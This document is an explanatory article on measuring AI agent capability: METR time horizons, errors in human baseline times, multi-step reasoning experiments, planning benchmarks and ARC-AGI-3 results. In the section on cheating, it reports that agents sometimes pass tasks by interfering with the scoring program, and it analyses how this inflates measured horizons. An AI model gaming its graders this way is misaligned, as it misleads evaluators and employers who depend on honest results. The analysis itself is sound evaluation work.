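| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
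| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

By then METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as "nearly saturated". To estimate a model's horizon, researchers need some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee points out that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could therefore have been a statistical artefact. For Mythos, METR gave only a lower bound, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

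### How the treatment of cheating changes a horizon

Agents sometimes pass a task without doing it, for example by interfering with the program that scores it. In June 2026 METR reported a 50% horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored such cheating. METR did not consider these figures robust.

Counting cheating as failure gives the lowest horizon, counting it as success gives the highest, and leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gives a value in between. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at 20-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in four, fails in three and cheats in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator leaves those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. With the slope from the Opus 4.5 example, these rates correspond to horizons of about 10, 33 and 85 hours.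 A moderate change in the success rate produces a large change in the horizon because the curve is so flat.

The highest value for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 24 times the lowest, a gap of roughly four and a half doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent rate. Both higher values also exceeded the length of the longest task in the set, which took people about 30 hours.

Which of the three rules to use depends on the purpose. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how much work an agent will do, because an employer gets nothing from a faked result. But an agent that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. The lowest horizon would then understate its ability, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a model is dangerous can't safely rely on it.

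### METR's update of November 2026

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update covers public models and concentrates on abilities that could speed up AI research. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones.

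The best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this figure to The Information, which named GPT-6 Astra as one of those models. Faisal gives a doubling time for task length of about 3.6 months, compared with about four months on the earlier chart. Task length would grow about tenfold in a year at the 3.6-month rate, eightfold at the four-month rate, and threefold at the 207-day rate that Kwa and colleagues measured in 2025.

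If Astra's 50% horizon is a 40-hour working week, the ratios between 50% and 80% horizons in earlier models would put its 80% horizon between about 4 and 8 hours. A manager who needs four successes in five should then expect Astra to handle tasks that take a person half a day to a day. This assumes that success falls with task length at a similar rate on the newer tasks, which may not be true.

METR also tested models on work that depends on judgement, and they did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's account of two of these tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

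One explanation is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This works well when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to judge, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. METR's earlier tasks all had automatic marking, so they came from the part of research work where this training is most effective.

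The result on evaluation design shows a gap but not its size. A model whose designs almost met the researchers' standard and a model whose designs were worthless would both score zero. The gap's size also depends on how often skilled people's designs would pass the same review. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. He said researchers need to do much more to fully understand the problem.

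A level defined as "can do a week of research work" would therefore have to specify the kind of work. Astra may already meet it for a programming task with an automatic test, but no tested model has met it for designing a useful evaluation.

### Why equal multiples are not equal steps

METR's charts use a logarithmic scale, on which every tenfold increase covers the same distance. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether these increases also represent equal improvements, using the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1 and results from 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time people take. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a spline, a curve whose steepness can vary.

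One analysis estimated how difficult each task was for AI from how long it takes people and which systems had completed it. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human completion time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A system can therefore extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

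For example, suppose three tasks take people 3 minutes, 30 minutes and 5 hours, and have difficulties of 1.0, 1.3 and 3.0 on a scale like the one Epoch AI uses, with a slope of 1. A system with a capability of 1.0 completes the 3-minute task 50% of the time, the 30-minute task 43% of the time and the 5-hour task 12% of the time. Its capability must rise by 0.3 to reach a 30-minute horizon, and by another 1.7 to reach a 5-hour horizon.

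The spline predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's accuracy measures. The improvement came mostly from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly those of the GPT-4 era. Some of the revised horizons fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For most individual systems, though, the data were too noisy to show which method was better.

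The finding affects what the horizons mean more than the overall trend, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also estimated each system's ability without converting it to minutes, and these estimates, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart therefore gives a good picture of progress on its own tasks, even though a horizon of, say, 10 minutes is a weaker guide than it appears to which tasks a system can do.

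Their result also gives a reason for caution about longer tasks. The data end at around 30 hours of human time, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. Going from one week to ten weeks could be easy if the longer tasks are mostly more of the same work, or very hard if they require the agent to keep revising its goals or to remember why it rejected an approach a month earlier.

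### Errors in the human times

A horizon can't be more accurate than the human times it is based on. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had no valid human measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The problem is worst for long tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and only five of them have measured times. The horizons of the strongest models therefore depend heavily on estimates of how long people would take.

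Even measured times can understate how long a task takes. In the original study, people made 558 attempts at the longer tasks and succeeded in 286, and METR averaged only the successful times. For example, if one person finishes in two hours and another gives up after six, the task's recorded length is two hours.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, recalculated the horizons with these uncertainties included. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so a 5-hour horizon would become about 6.4 to 7.4 hours. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. The largest effect came from assuming that METR's testers as a group were faster or slower than average by as much as individuals typically differ from one another. This moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction,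 so a 5-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 2 to 11.5 hours.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that changes all the human times by the same factor cancels out. If horizons rose from 1 hour to 4 hours but all the human times should have been twice as long, the correct rise is from 2 hours to 8, which is still two doublings in the same period.

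An error that grows with task length would not cancel out, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one. METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest testers, who would finish them quickly and make them look too short. In that case, the 4-hour horizon might really be 8 hours while the 1-hour horizon stayed the same, so the models' horizon would have doubled three times instead of twice. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

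How long a task takes also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues compared people on a small set of real fixes to METR's own software, and contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, who knew the code well. The AI agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times but were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times. A task that takes a contractor ten hours might take a maintainer between half an hour and two hours. A ten-hour horizon is therefore less impressive to an experienced team than to a company that would have to hire an outsider. This makes a time horizon partly norm-referenced, although METR states it in hours.

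### Differences between kinds of work

Kwa and colleagues found that a model's horizon could differ by a large factor between domains. When they applied their method to the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, they found that horizons doubled about every 70 days, half the 143 days they found for models of the same period on their own tasks. They suspected that the time estimates for SWE-bench, which assume someone familiar with the code, were too low for the easier repairs.

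Tasks that involve using an ordinary computer have been harder for AI than METR's programming tasks. The benchmark *OSWorld 2.0* has 108 of these computer-use tasks, and two annotators estimated how long each would take a person. The table in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) shows how often GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that preceded GPT-6 Astra, met every requirement of a task.

| Estimated human time | Tasks | Fully completed |
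|---|---|---|
| under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% |
| 45 to 89 minutes | 21 | 19.0% |
| 90 to 136 minutes | 24 | 16.7% |
| 137 to 162 minutes | 21 | 4.8% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0.0% |

Success falls as tasks get longer on OSWorld 2.0, as it does on METR's tasks, but it starts much lower. GPT-5.5 completed fewer than half of the tasks in even the shortest group, whereas the older GPT-5 had a horizon of about three hours on METR's tasks. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks measure human time differently and these OSWorld 2.0 results give no credit for a nearly finished task. It still shows that a model's time horizon on programming tasks is a poor guide to how well it does office work on a computer.

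In some domains, human time hardly predicts AI success. A two-hour time horizon means little if a model is about as likely to fail a five-minute task as a five-hour one. METR found a low correlation between human time and AI success for questions about videos, and doubted that a time horizon was a sound measure there. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time was a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

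Mathematics is a better fit. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical problems solved with code and found the horizons useful for ranking models. But it treats the logistic curve as a convenient summary of results, not as an explanation of why models fail. The horizons depend on the choice of people, problems and attempts, so a two-hour horizon on these problems does not represent the same level of ability as a two-hour horizon on METR's tasks.

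### Criticisms and METR's replies

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people from its own circles. Much of his criticism of the tasks comes from METR's own list of how they differ from real work: a program can score every task, agents don't have to work with or compete against others, few tasks require them to conserve a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely has severe consequences.

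Kwa and colleagues had tried to find out how much such differences matter. They rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a limited resource. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on both kinds. The similar rate is good evidence against the claim that progress happens only on tidy tasks, though the lower success on messy tasks supports Witkin's claim that the horizons are too long for real work. Even the messy tasks were marked automatically, so the comparison couldn't show how models do when success is a matter of judgement. METR's November tests address that omission more directly.

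*How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set seemed to have only six tasks that take people between 2 and 4 hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore raise a model's horizon by training it on such contests, with little effect on its other abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of the six, perhaps because Anthropic was cautious about training it in cybersecurity. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15 when it created Time Horizon 1.1, which makes it harder to raise the horizon through such training but doesn't rule it out.

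In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus makes a different complaint about the alarm that followed the Mythos result in May 2026. He argues that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. He also notes that METR's tasks would still be far from saturated if it required success rates of 80% or 95%, and that real engineers may oversee projects lasting months or years. METR does publish 80% horizons, which partly answers him, but its data can't provide reliable horizons at 95%, the kind of success rate many businesses would care about. Marcus also attributes much of the recent progress to better tools and harnesses, not to the models themselves.

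Measured horizons can also understate what agents can do. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (March 2026), by a METR staff member, describes agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, work that would take a person many weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but they were better than the agents' horizons would have suggested. These projects were very precisely specified, and an agent building a compiler can test its work against existing programs at every stage. On less tidy work, agents can do worse than their horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks lasting two to four hours. That is far below the rate that Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives as an extrapolation from METR's chart.

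## Experiments on multi-step reasoning

An AI system can fail a long task because one step is hard, or because there are so many steps that it is likely to make a mistake somewhere. METR's time horizons reflect both causes, since its longer tasks differ from its shorter ones in more than length. Controlled experiments can separate the two by keeping every step easy and adding more steps.

### How errors accumulate

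Suppose a system gets each step of a task right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single wrong step spoils the result. Its chance of getting n steps right is then pⁿ. The number of steps it can complete at a success rate of s is

n = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
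| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

The error rate in each row is a tenth of that in the row above, so the feasible task is about ten times as long. But the gains in accuracy shrink from 9 percentage points to 0.9 and then to 0.09, so a test of single steps can make AI systems seem further from completing a much longer task than they are.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to explain how task length can keep doubling while scores on short tests seem to level off. To go from an even chance of completing one step to an even chance of completing two, a system must raise its accuracy per step from 50% to 71%. To go from 64 steps to 128, it only has to raise it from 98.9% to 99.5%. The formula doesn't show how hard that smaller improvement is to make, and halving an error rate of 1% could take more work than halving one of 50%.

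The formula also assumes that the system never corrects a mistake. Suppose it gets 1% of steps wrong but notices and corrects nine in ten of those mistakes. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an uncorrected error, and the length of task it completes half the time rises from 69 steps to 693, the same increase as if it had made a tenth as many mistakes and corrected none.

### Ord's constant failure rate

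Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data, measuring task length in minutes of human work instead of steps. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute, so its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

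If the failure rate is constant, the ratio between horizons at different success rates is fixed. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, as in METR's latest update, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon did.

Ord considered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured ratio of a quarter close enough, given the noise, but Kwa and colleagues found ratios as low as a sixth.

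One possible explanation, which Ord raised in a footnote, is that some tasks are riskier per minute than others. Suppose an agent's half-life is 10 minutes on half of the tasks and 320 minutes on the rest. Its 50% horizon over all the tasks is then 37 minutes and its 80% horizon is 7 minutes, less than a fifth as long, even though the failure rate is constant within every task.

In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord dropped the assumption that agents fail at a constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a curve that lets the failure rate change, and for every model the rate seemed to fall as the task went on. It fell faster for people, possibly because they are better at recovering from mistakes. The new curve put 99% horizons at about a twentieth of the length that METR's curve implies, but it wasn't clear from the data which curve was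 right.

The mixture of tasks in the example would produce the same apparent decline. Most attempts at the risky tasks fail early, so those that last longer are mainly at the safer tasks, and the average failure rate falls even though no task becomes safer. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* uses repeated attempts to tell these explanations apart. If the failure rate within each task is constant, two attempts at one-hour tasks should both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour task. If the rate falls during a task, two successes should be less common than one success at a two-hour task, because both attempts have to get through the riskier early part.

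In METR's data, no model was clearly less likely to succeed at both of two equally long tasks than at one task twice as long. The five strongest models in the older of METR's two public data sets were clearly more likely to succeed at both, which suggests that their failure rate rises as a task goes on. In the newer data set, this result disappears when the analysis includes only tasks with measured human times. The older result could also mean that a two-hour task is more than twice as hard for an agent as a one-hour task. Researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths to settle whether the failure rate rises.

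### Carrying out a plan supplied in advance

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary in which each common five-letter word had a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "table" is 12 and "river" is −5, the total after those two words is 7.

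Nearly all of the models, which had 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, got the first step right almost every time when they answered without writing out their reasoning. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point, so its accuracy must have fallen along the way. Larger models lasted for more turns even when smaller ones were nearly perfect on the first step.

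To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers and measured its accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct record, the largest models they tested, with more than 200 billion parameters, were still almost perfect. When the record contained more wrong answers, the models made more mistakes on the new step. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a pattern of errors if its record is full of them.

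Reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models didn't have this problem, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get the right result, or because the researchers removed the reasoning from earlier turns and the models worked out each turn afresh. Removing the record of earlier turns also helped models without reasoning, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

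The researchers then gave reasoning models many words at once and looked for the longest list the models could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column gives the accuracy per step that this length would imply if errors were independent.

| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
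| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5's list was 18 times as long as Gemini's, but the implied difference in accuracy is less than 0.2 percentage points.

These models are now more than a year old, and adding numbers is much simpler than most work. An agent choosing among many possible actions can make kinds of mistakes that aren't possible in this task. But Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning on more realistic benchmarks, including one in which agents shop online.

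*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied task length more widely, with 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a curve with a constant failure rate per step fitted best, as in Ord's original model. In most of the others, results were nearly perfect up to some length and then fell suddenly, so one cannot predict failure on longer versions from success on shorter ones. The type of task mattered almost as much as the choice of model, so a horizon measured in steps, like one measured in hours, applies only to the kind of task it was measured on.

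### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known evidence of a cliff comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025), which gave reasoning models four puzzles that could be made gradually larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, two rows of pieces have to swap places. River Crossing limits who can travel or wait together, and Blocks World requires the player to rearrange stacks of blocks.

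Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the models began to fail almost every time. If Claude's success rate with five disks was 97%, a constant error rate per move would give it a 78% success rate with eight. A constant error rate therefore can't explain such a steep drop.

Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks, but with 12 disks it made its first mistake within 50 moves. Models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size they could not solve, even though they had room for more. From these and their other findings, Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked problem-solving skills that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

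*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) blamed the design of the tests. Lawsen says Claude Opus wrote most of this reply. At about 10 tokens per move, a Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks needs roughly 330,000 tokens, but Shojaee and colleagues allowed 64,000. Models sometimes wrote that they would stop to avoid making the answer too long. River Crossing also has no solution for six or more pairs of people with a boat that holds three, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models down for failing to solve impossible puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticises the unsolvable instances.

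Lawsen then asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and most of the answers were correct. The test was small, and the program is a standard exercise that the models had probably seen in training. The test shows that the models could state the method, but not that they could carry it out.

Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper to leave out River Crossing with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. The criticism doesn't explain the remaining failures, as Lawsen partly concedes. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move came after about 40 moves, far below the output limit. Models also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Lawsen suggests that the models misjudged how much they could write and stopped early, but that explains a shortened answer better than an illegal move.

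The experiment gives a clearer result about execution than about planning. When Shojaee and colleagues put the full method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models failed at about the same puzzle size as they did without it, and the same happened in Checker Jumping. The lack of a plan can't have been the main obstacle in those runs. River Crossing is different because the models had to find the solution themselves, and they failed even though it was short.

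### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without built-in reasoning. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right has practically no chance of finishing such a task in one run. Their harness, called MAKER, made success likely in three ways:

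1. It called the model afresh for every move and supplied only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replied with the next move and the new position.
2. It took at least three answers for each move and kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.
3. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because the model was often confused when it wrote them.

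In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. If each vote is right with probability p and the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

If each vote is 99.9% accurate and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, a wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, so the whole solution has a 99.9% chance of being right. At 99% accuracy per vote, the same lead gives only a 34% chance, but a lead of four raises it to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even a much longer task would need few extra votes per step.

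The method requires small steps. If each answer covered 10,000 moves, a model with 99.9% accuracy per move would get them all right only about once in 22,000 attempts, far too rarely for a vote to work. This may be why Sinha and colleagues gained little by voting on the totals of long lists.

Voting also fails if the model makes the same mistake every time. In two runs on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, GPT-4.1-mini got no move wrong in both runs. But in the full solution, one move took 18 rounds of voting, and without the discarding rule more moves would have started with two wrong votes. The method would fail on a real project with a few steps that the model consistently gets wrong, however many votes it used.

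The result shows that an unreliable model can be part of a very reliable process, and that the failures at eight disks did not come from an inability to make individual moves correctly. The harness handled part of the task, since ordinary software passed the position from one call to the next and counted the votes.

Meyerson and colleagues tested much less of whether models could find a method, because they supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. Models often suggest the same strategy when asked, but it is famous. In most real projects, nobody has a list of steps at the start, and the information needed for the next step may not fit into a short description. The researchers have begun to let models divide a task themselves and report promising results on multiplying large numbers, another problem with a well-known method.

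### What multi-step reasoning requires

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A layer can do many operations at once, but an operation that depends on another's result has to happen in a later layer. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a network is given a list of 1,000 swaps and must immediately say where the ball ends up. It may run out of layers before it can work through the swaps in order.

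Writing intermediate results removes this limit. After each swap, the model can write down where the ball is, read that back and use all its layers again for the next swap. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a general version of this for networks of fixed depth and limited numerical precision. With T written steps, such a network can solve any problem that a circuit of T logical operations can. Without them, it can solve only a much smaller class of problems. In experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks such as combining a series of rearrangements, which is the cup problem in mathematical form.

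The number of written steps has to grow with the problem. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that if it grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, from about 10 steps for 1,000 tokens to 20 for a million, the model still can't solve problems outside a known class of highly parallel ones. Adding layers at the same rate does help, because it lets a network work out whether a path connects two points in a diagram, which a network of fixed depth probably can't do for diagrams of every size.

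These proofs concern what a network could compute with the right settings, rather than what it will learn in training. Experiments show a similar pattern. According to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), each operation added to a chain made Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, two to three times less likely to succeed. When Sinha and colleagues made models answer immediately, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, couldn't reliably add more than six numbers from the dictionary, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, managed over 100.

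A system also has to keep track of its intermediate results. Sinha and colleagues found that models were much more accurate when looking up numbers and adding them were separate tasks than when they had to do both and keep a running total. In the Tower of Hanoi, a model that lists only moves has to infer the position of every disk from all the moves so far. MAKER instead had the model write out the new position after each move. *LEAD* (2026), which studies the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, records moves and positions separately, so researchers can see whether a model chose a wrong move or chose correctly and then updated the position wrongly. Clearer records may fix the second mistake but won't improve the choice of moves.

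Finally, a system has to detect its errors before they spoil later steps. Shojaee and colleagues examined Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning on puzzles. On the hardest ones, the model often settled on a wrong solution early and used the rest of its output on it. On easy puzzles, it went on exploring wrong solutions after finding the right one. It evidently couldn't reliably identify which of its solutions were correct.

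An outside signal, such as the length of an answer, can be more dependable than the model's own judgement. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote more than about 700 tokens for a single move, it was wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter answers. MAKER could therefore discard many bad answers without knowing the right one. Like voting, however, such signals only catch mistakes within a step. If the strategy in the prompt had been wrong, the model could have followed it perfectly for a million moves without solving the puzzle.

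## Experiments on planning and unfamiliar environments

GPT-4.1-mini could make a million correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi because its harness supplied the strategy. Finding a strategy is planning, which researchers can define precisely and test separately from execution.

### What planning is and what it requires

A planning problem consists of a start state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action is possible, and effects, which are the changes it makes. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start state to one where the goal holds, and planning is the search for a plan.

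Suppose three blocks are on a table. Block C is on top of A, and B stands alone. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The only action is to move one block onto the table or onto another block. Its preconditions are that nothing is on top of the block being moved or on the block it moves to. Its effects are that the block is in its new place and that whatever was under it is free. The shortest plan has three moves:

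1. Move C to the table.
2. Move B onto C.
3. Move A onto B.

Achieving the two parts of the goal one at a time wastes moves, whichever part comes first. A planner that starts with "A on B" moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then has to take A off again to put B on C. A planner that starts with "B on C" puts B on C while C is still on A, and then has to take both off to free A.

This example requires predicting effects (moving C will free A), comparing alternatives (moving C first is better than moving B first) and setting subgoals (A has to be free, although this isn't part of the stated goal). If a block slips or is glued down, the planner also has to notice that its prediction failed and make a new plan. The search grows quickly with the number of blocks. Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements, while ten have about 59 million.

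### Problems with complete rules

Early language models could not reliably solve even simple planning problems, such as the block-stacking problems in the common benchmark PlanBench, which have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The models failed almost completely when researchers replaced familiar words in the problems with meaningless ones. This change does not affect the logic of a problem, because an action called "stack" has the same preconditions and effects if its name is a random string. Many researchers concluded that language models matched familiar text and could not plan.

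Those results are now out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested newer models, including one from 2026, on 360 much harder problems. They generated 45 new examples of each of eight kinds of problem from an international planning competition, so that models could not have seen the answers. The largest block problem had 477 blocks, and some plans needed more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the formal rules, two solved examples from other kinds of problem and a list of common mistakes, but no tools. A program checked every plan.

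The comparison was with three classical planners, programs written to search for plans. Each had 30 minutes per problem, and any valid plan counted, regardless of its length.

| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
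| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

With random names, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 6% fewer. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised a disguised problem from its structure, for example by identifying a grid with objects to push as the puzzle game Sokoban. But recognition can't explain most of its success, because it never identified four of the eight kinds of problem, and the number it solved in those four fell only from 141 to 134, about the same proportion as in the four it did recognise.

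Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner, depends on the mix of problems. Gemini solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. Without those problems, the planner would lead 211 to 201. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models did especially well where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions. They did worse on problems such as Sokoban, in which pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Gemini solved 15 Sokoban problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

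A long plan doesn't necessarily require a difficult search. Gemini often solved block problems by putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up. This method always works and moves no block more than twice, so it requires carefully tracking the blocks' positions but hardly any comparison of alternatives. It would often fail if the task were to find the shortest plan, where Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners still have a decisive advantage. Classical planners also need far less computation, and can solve some of these problems in seconds on one processor.

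Even so, the models kept track of very long plans. GPT-5 found a valid plan with 1,729 steps, while older models failed at the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes only 255 moves. The results also weaken the suggestion from psychological test profiles that planning is a general weakness of language models, although those profiles covered different systems and questions.

### Environments without instructions

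A formal planning problem comes with complete and correct rules, so a planner never has to discover what an action does. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small turn-based games made by ARC Prize, players are not told what the keys do or how to win. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to experiment, work out the rules and guess the goal before planning. Later levels combine what the player learned on earlier ones. *Schema* (2026), which tests a method for playing the games, counts 183 levels in the 25 public games.

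The benchmark scores efficiency as well as success. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent completes it in a actions, then, up to a cap slightly above the human standard,

level score = (h / a)²

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline on a level scores 25% for that level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark, gives later levels more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. An agent that matches the baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third and never finishes the fourth scores (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 25%.

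The score counts only actions in the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that it ignores internal computation, so an agent may spend hours comparing plans before it acts. The score therefore measures how much experience a system needs rather than how much computation it uses. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

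ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the environments means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished every level. ARC Prize excluded games that did not meet this threshold. Because the baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among only the people who completed it, matching the baseline on every level is much harder than playing like an average person. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

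### From near zero to saturation in six months

Scores on the semi-private games, a set of 55 that ARC Prize keeps unpublished for testing commercial models, rose very quickly in 2026.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

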